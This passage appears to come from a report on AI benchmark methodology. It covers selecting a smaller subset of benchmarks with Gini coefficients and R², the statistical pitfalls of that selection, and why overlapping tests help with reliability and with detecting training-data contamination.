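g is the *Gini coefficient* of the benchmark's scores, which is the average gap between two models' scores divided by twice the average score. It is large when a benchmark separates models widely. R² is the share of the variation in b's scores that a weighted sum of the chosen benchmarks can reproduce. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a benchmark contributes nothing if all models score the same on it or if the chosen set predicts its scores perfectly.

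| Step | Benchmark | What it tests | g | R² | Contribution | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | pointing to a described place | 0.343 | 0 | 0.343 | 38.8% |
| 2 | MindCube | combining several views of a scene | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 54.6% |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | spatial reasoning about video | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.114 | 67.5% |
| 4 | BLINK | perception across several images | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.097 | 78.5% |
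| 5 | Where2Place | pointing to free space | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.058 | 85.0% |

Where2Place has the second-highest Gini coefficient, but the procedure passes over it three times because RefSpatial-Bench already covers most of what it measures. The four selected benchmarks provide 78.5% of the total contribution of all 12. Starting the procedure with any of the other three leads to the same four.

The 78.5% is a share of this measure, and other reasonable measures would give different results. The Gini coefficient, for instance, depends on whether we count right answers or errors. RefSpatial-Bench has a high coefficient partly because its average score is only 30%. If we recalculate the coefficients from error rates, SAT, a test of reasoning about movement, has the highest and would be the first choice. Navasardyan and Davtyan deliberately penalise benchmarks on which models already score well.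 This is sensible for a suite that has to last, but they haven't tested other measures of spread.

The later steps also exaggerate how predictable the remaining benchmarks are. At step 11, the ten chosen benchmarks account for 94.6% of the variation in ERQA, a test of planning for robots. But only 27 models had all the necessary scores, and with so few models, ten columns of random numbers would account for about 38%. When Navasardyan and Davtyan predicted each model's ERQA score from a fit to the other models, R² fell to 0.71. The eight benchmarks outside the core set probably contribute more than the calculation suggests.

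Greedy selection can also miss the best combination because it never reverses an earlier choice. With 12 benchmarks there are only 495 possible sets of four, so an evaluator can check them all.

When choosing a subset of benchmarks, the choice of what to preserve matters more than the search method. Wang chose benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. With two benchmarks, the resulting ranking agreed with the full ranking better than a random pair's did (Kendall's τ of 0.71 against 0.53), but this advantage was gone with seven. Across 200 random sets of six benchmarks, the share of variation a set captured was almost unrelated to how well it preserved the ranking (a correlation of 0.09).

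An evaluator who believes that the old average was distorted should not judge a smaller suite by how well it reproduces that average. Sha and Zhao checked every set of four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro best reproduced the full ranking. That set includes both near-duplicates, presumably because the full average counts their shared skill twice and a set has to do the same to match it. Sha and Zhao also tried IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which overlap less, but that set kept only five of the original top ten models.

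### Reasons to keep overlapping tests

Two tests of the same skill measure it more reliably than one. If each has a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen models, also notes that redundancy can reduce the variance of an evaluation and help cover a domain thoroughly. An evaluator who weights by groups can still run both tests and count the skill once.

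Duplicates also help detect *contamination*, which happens when test items end up in a model's training data. Wang notes that redundancy protects against models that fit one benchmark too closely. If Java scores have always been about five points above Python scores, a model that scores 85 on Java and 20 on Python may have seen the Java answers in training, or it may be a genuine specialist like model E. Evaluators could find out which by testing it on new Java items, but without the Python score they would have no reason to check.

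Tests can stop overlapping when new models arrive, so Sha and Zhao advise recalculating the correlations as models change. Navasardyan and Davtyan's audit of robotics benchmarks suggests which overlaps are most likely to disappear. They used nine general benchmarks to estimate each model's overall ability, then removed its effect. The average correlation between the audit's 12 benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The correlation between ERQA and EmbSpatial fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so they had agreed mainly because better models do better on both. A developer who trained a model for only one of them could probably raise that score without raising the other. The two pointing benchmarks still correlated at 0.80, which makes them safer to treat as duplicates.

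*Qwen-Scope* instead looks for overlap inside a single model. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate features, and records which features each benchmark's items activate. MATH activated 63% of the features that GSM8K activated, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's features. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite with MATH can safely drop the easier GSM8K.

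That conclusion is reasonable for ranking models during development, which is the intended use of the report's redundancy measure, but it is risky for a claim about reliability. MATH did not activate 37% of GSM8K's features, and a model that solves competition problems could still make mistakes on everyday arithmetic. The difference between 63% and 10% is also partly due to size, because MATH has 5,000 items and GSM8K has 1,319, and more items usually activate more features.

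Cost is the main argument for dropping tests, and rotating tests is one way to reduce it. Wang suggests a permanent core of four benchmarks (MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU) and a rotating selection of the others. A developer could use this set for routine checks and run the full suite before a release. The full runs would show whether tests whose results used to agree still do.
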